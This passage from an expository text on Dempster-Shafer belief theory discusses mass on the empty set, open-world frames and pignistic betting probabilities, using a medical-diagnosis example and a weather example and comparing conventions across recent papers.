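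Another way is to postpone the decision when m(∅) exceeds a threshold. Smets, however, sees no sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable conflict. Harmless repetition could also push m(∅) past a fixed threshold. With the unchanging snow forecast from Powell and colleagues, m(∅) exceeds the two witnesses' 0.42 after six readings.

A threshold also ignores the harm a delay can do. Ordinary decision theory would have the hospital wait for another test if the expected benefit outweighed that harm. But the betting probability of a tumour is already 1, so the pignistic calculation gives a further test no value, and the advice to wait has to come from outside it. In a related result, He and colleagues prove that once Dempster's rule has ruled out an answer in this way, no later evidence combined by the same rule can bring it back.

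Changing the frame alters the calculation. If the hospital adds the question of whether each doctor is right, a 1 per cent doubt about each doctor again puts meningitis and concussion at about 0.49 each. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. Treating at once is then worth about 49, and a test that settled the diagnosis would be worth up to 51. The hospital now has a reason to wait, which it can weigh against the risk of delay. But this calculation needs a reliability for each doctor, and sometimes nobody can supply one. Pichon allows for such cases, advising that one try to find and revise the assumption that failed but accepting that, if it isn't clear which one failed, one can leave the mass on the empty set, as Smets does.

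### Conventions in recent work

Most recent authors set m(∅) to zero, including some who write about the open world. In *A Distance Measure for Random Permutation Set*, Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2025) develop their measure from the perspective of the transferable belief model. They mention that a positive m(∅) usually stands for conflict or an open world, but then assume a closed world.

| Work | Mass on the empty set | Treatment of unlisted answers |
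|---|---|---|
| Fioretti | Allowed | Conflict measures the fear of them |
| Cheng and colleagues | Zero | None, since they assume a closed world |
| He and colleagues | Zero | Pool the sources' lists |
| Skau and colleagues | Zero | Mass on "not these" |
| Pichon | Allowed, as a sign of inconsistent assumptions | Enlarge the frame when a new answer appears |
| Denœux | Not needed for missing answers | None, since the frame contains every possible answer |

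Skau and colleagues see an advantage in their convention because it removes the need to explain what it means to believe that nothing is true. Their sets also distinguish "none of the listed answers" from a contradiction, whereas m(∅) combines them. The first is an ordinary claim that can receive mass, while the rule normalises the second away.

Betting requires sharing a set's mass equally among its members, which is impossible for "anything but snow" because it has no definite number of members. One solution is to fix a list of possibilities just before betting. With 0.4 on rain and 0.6 on "anything but snow", the betting probability of rain is 0.7 if the list is rain, snow and hail, and 0.6 if it also includes sleet. Skau and colleagues warn that the probability may not be stable when the list is probably incomplete.

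They also give a formula for betting without fixing a list. It treats an open-ended set as infinitely large, so a listed answer gets no share of that set's mass. Their example puts a mass of 0.4 on rain, 0.2 on "rain or snow", 0.3 on "anything but snow" and 0.1 on anything at all. The formula gives rain 0.5 and snow 0.1, and leaves 0.4 for everything else. But they print 0.85 and 0.15, which follow from a list containing only rain and snow. Anyone who bets on rain at 0.85 has ruled out hail, although the masses give it a plausibility of 0.4.
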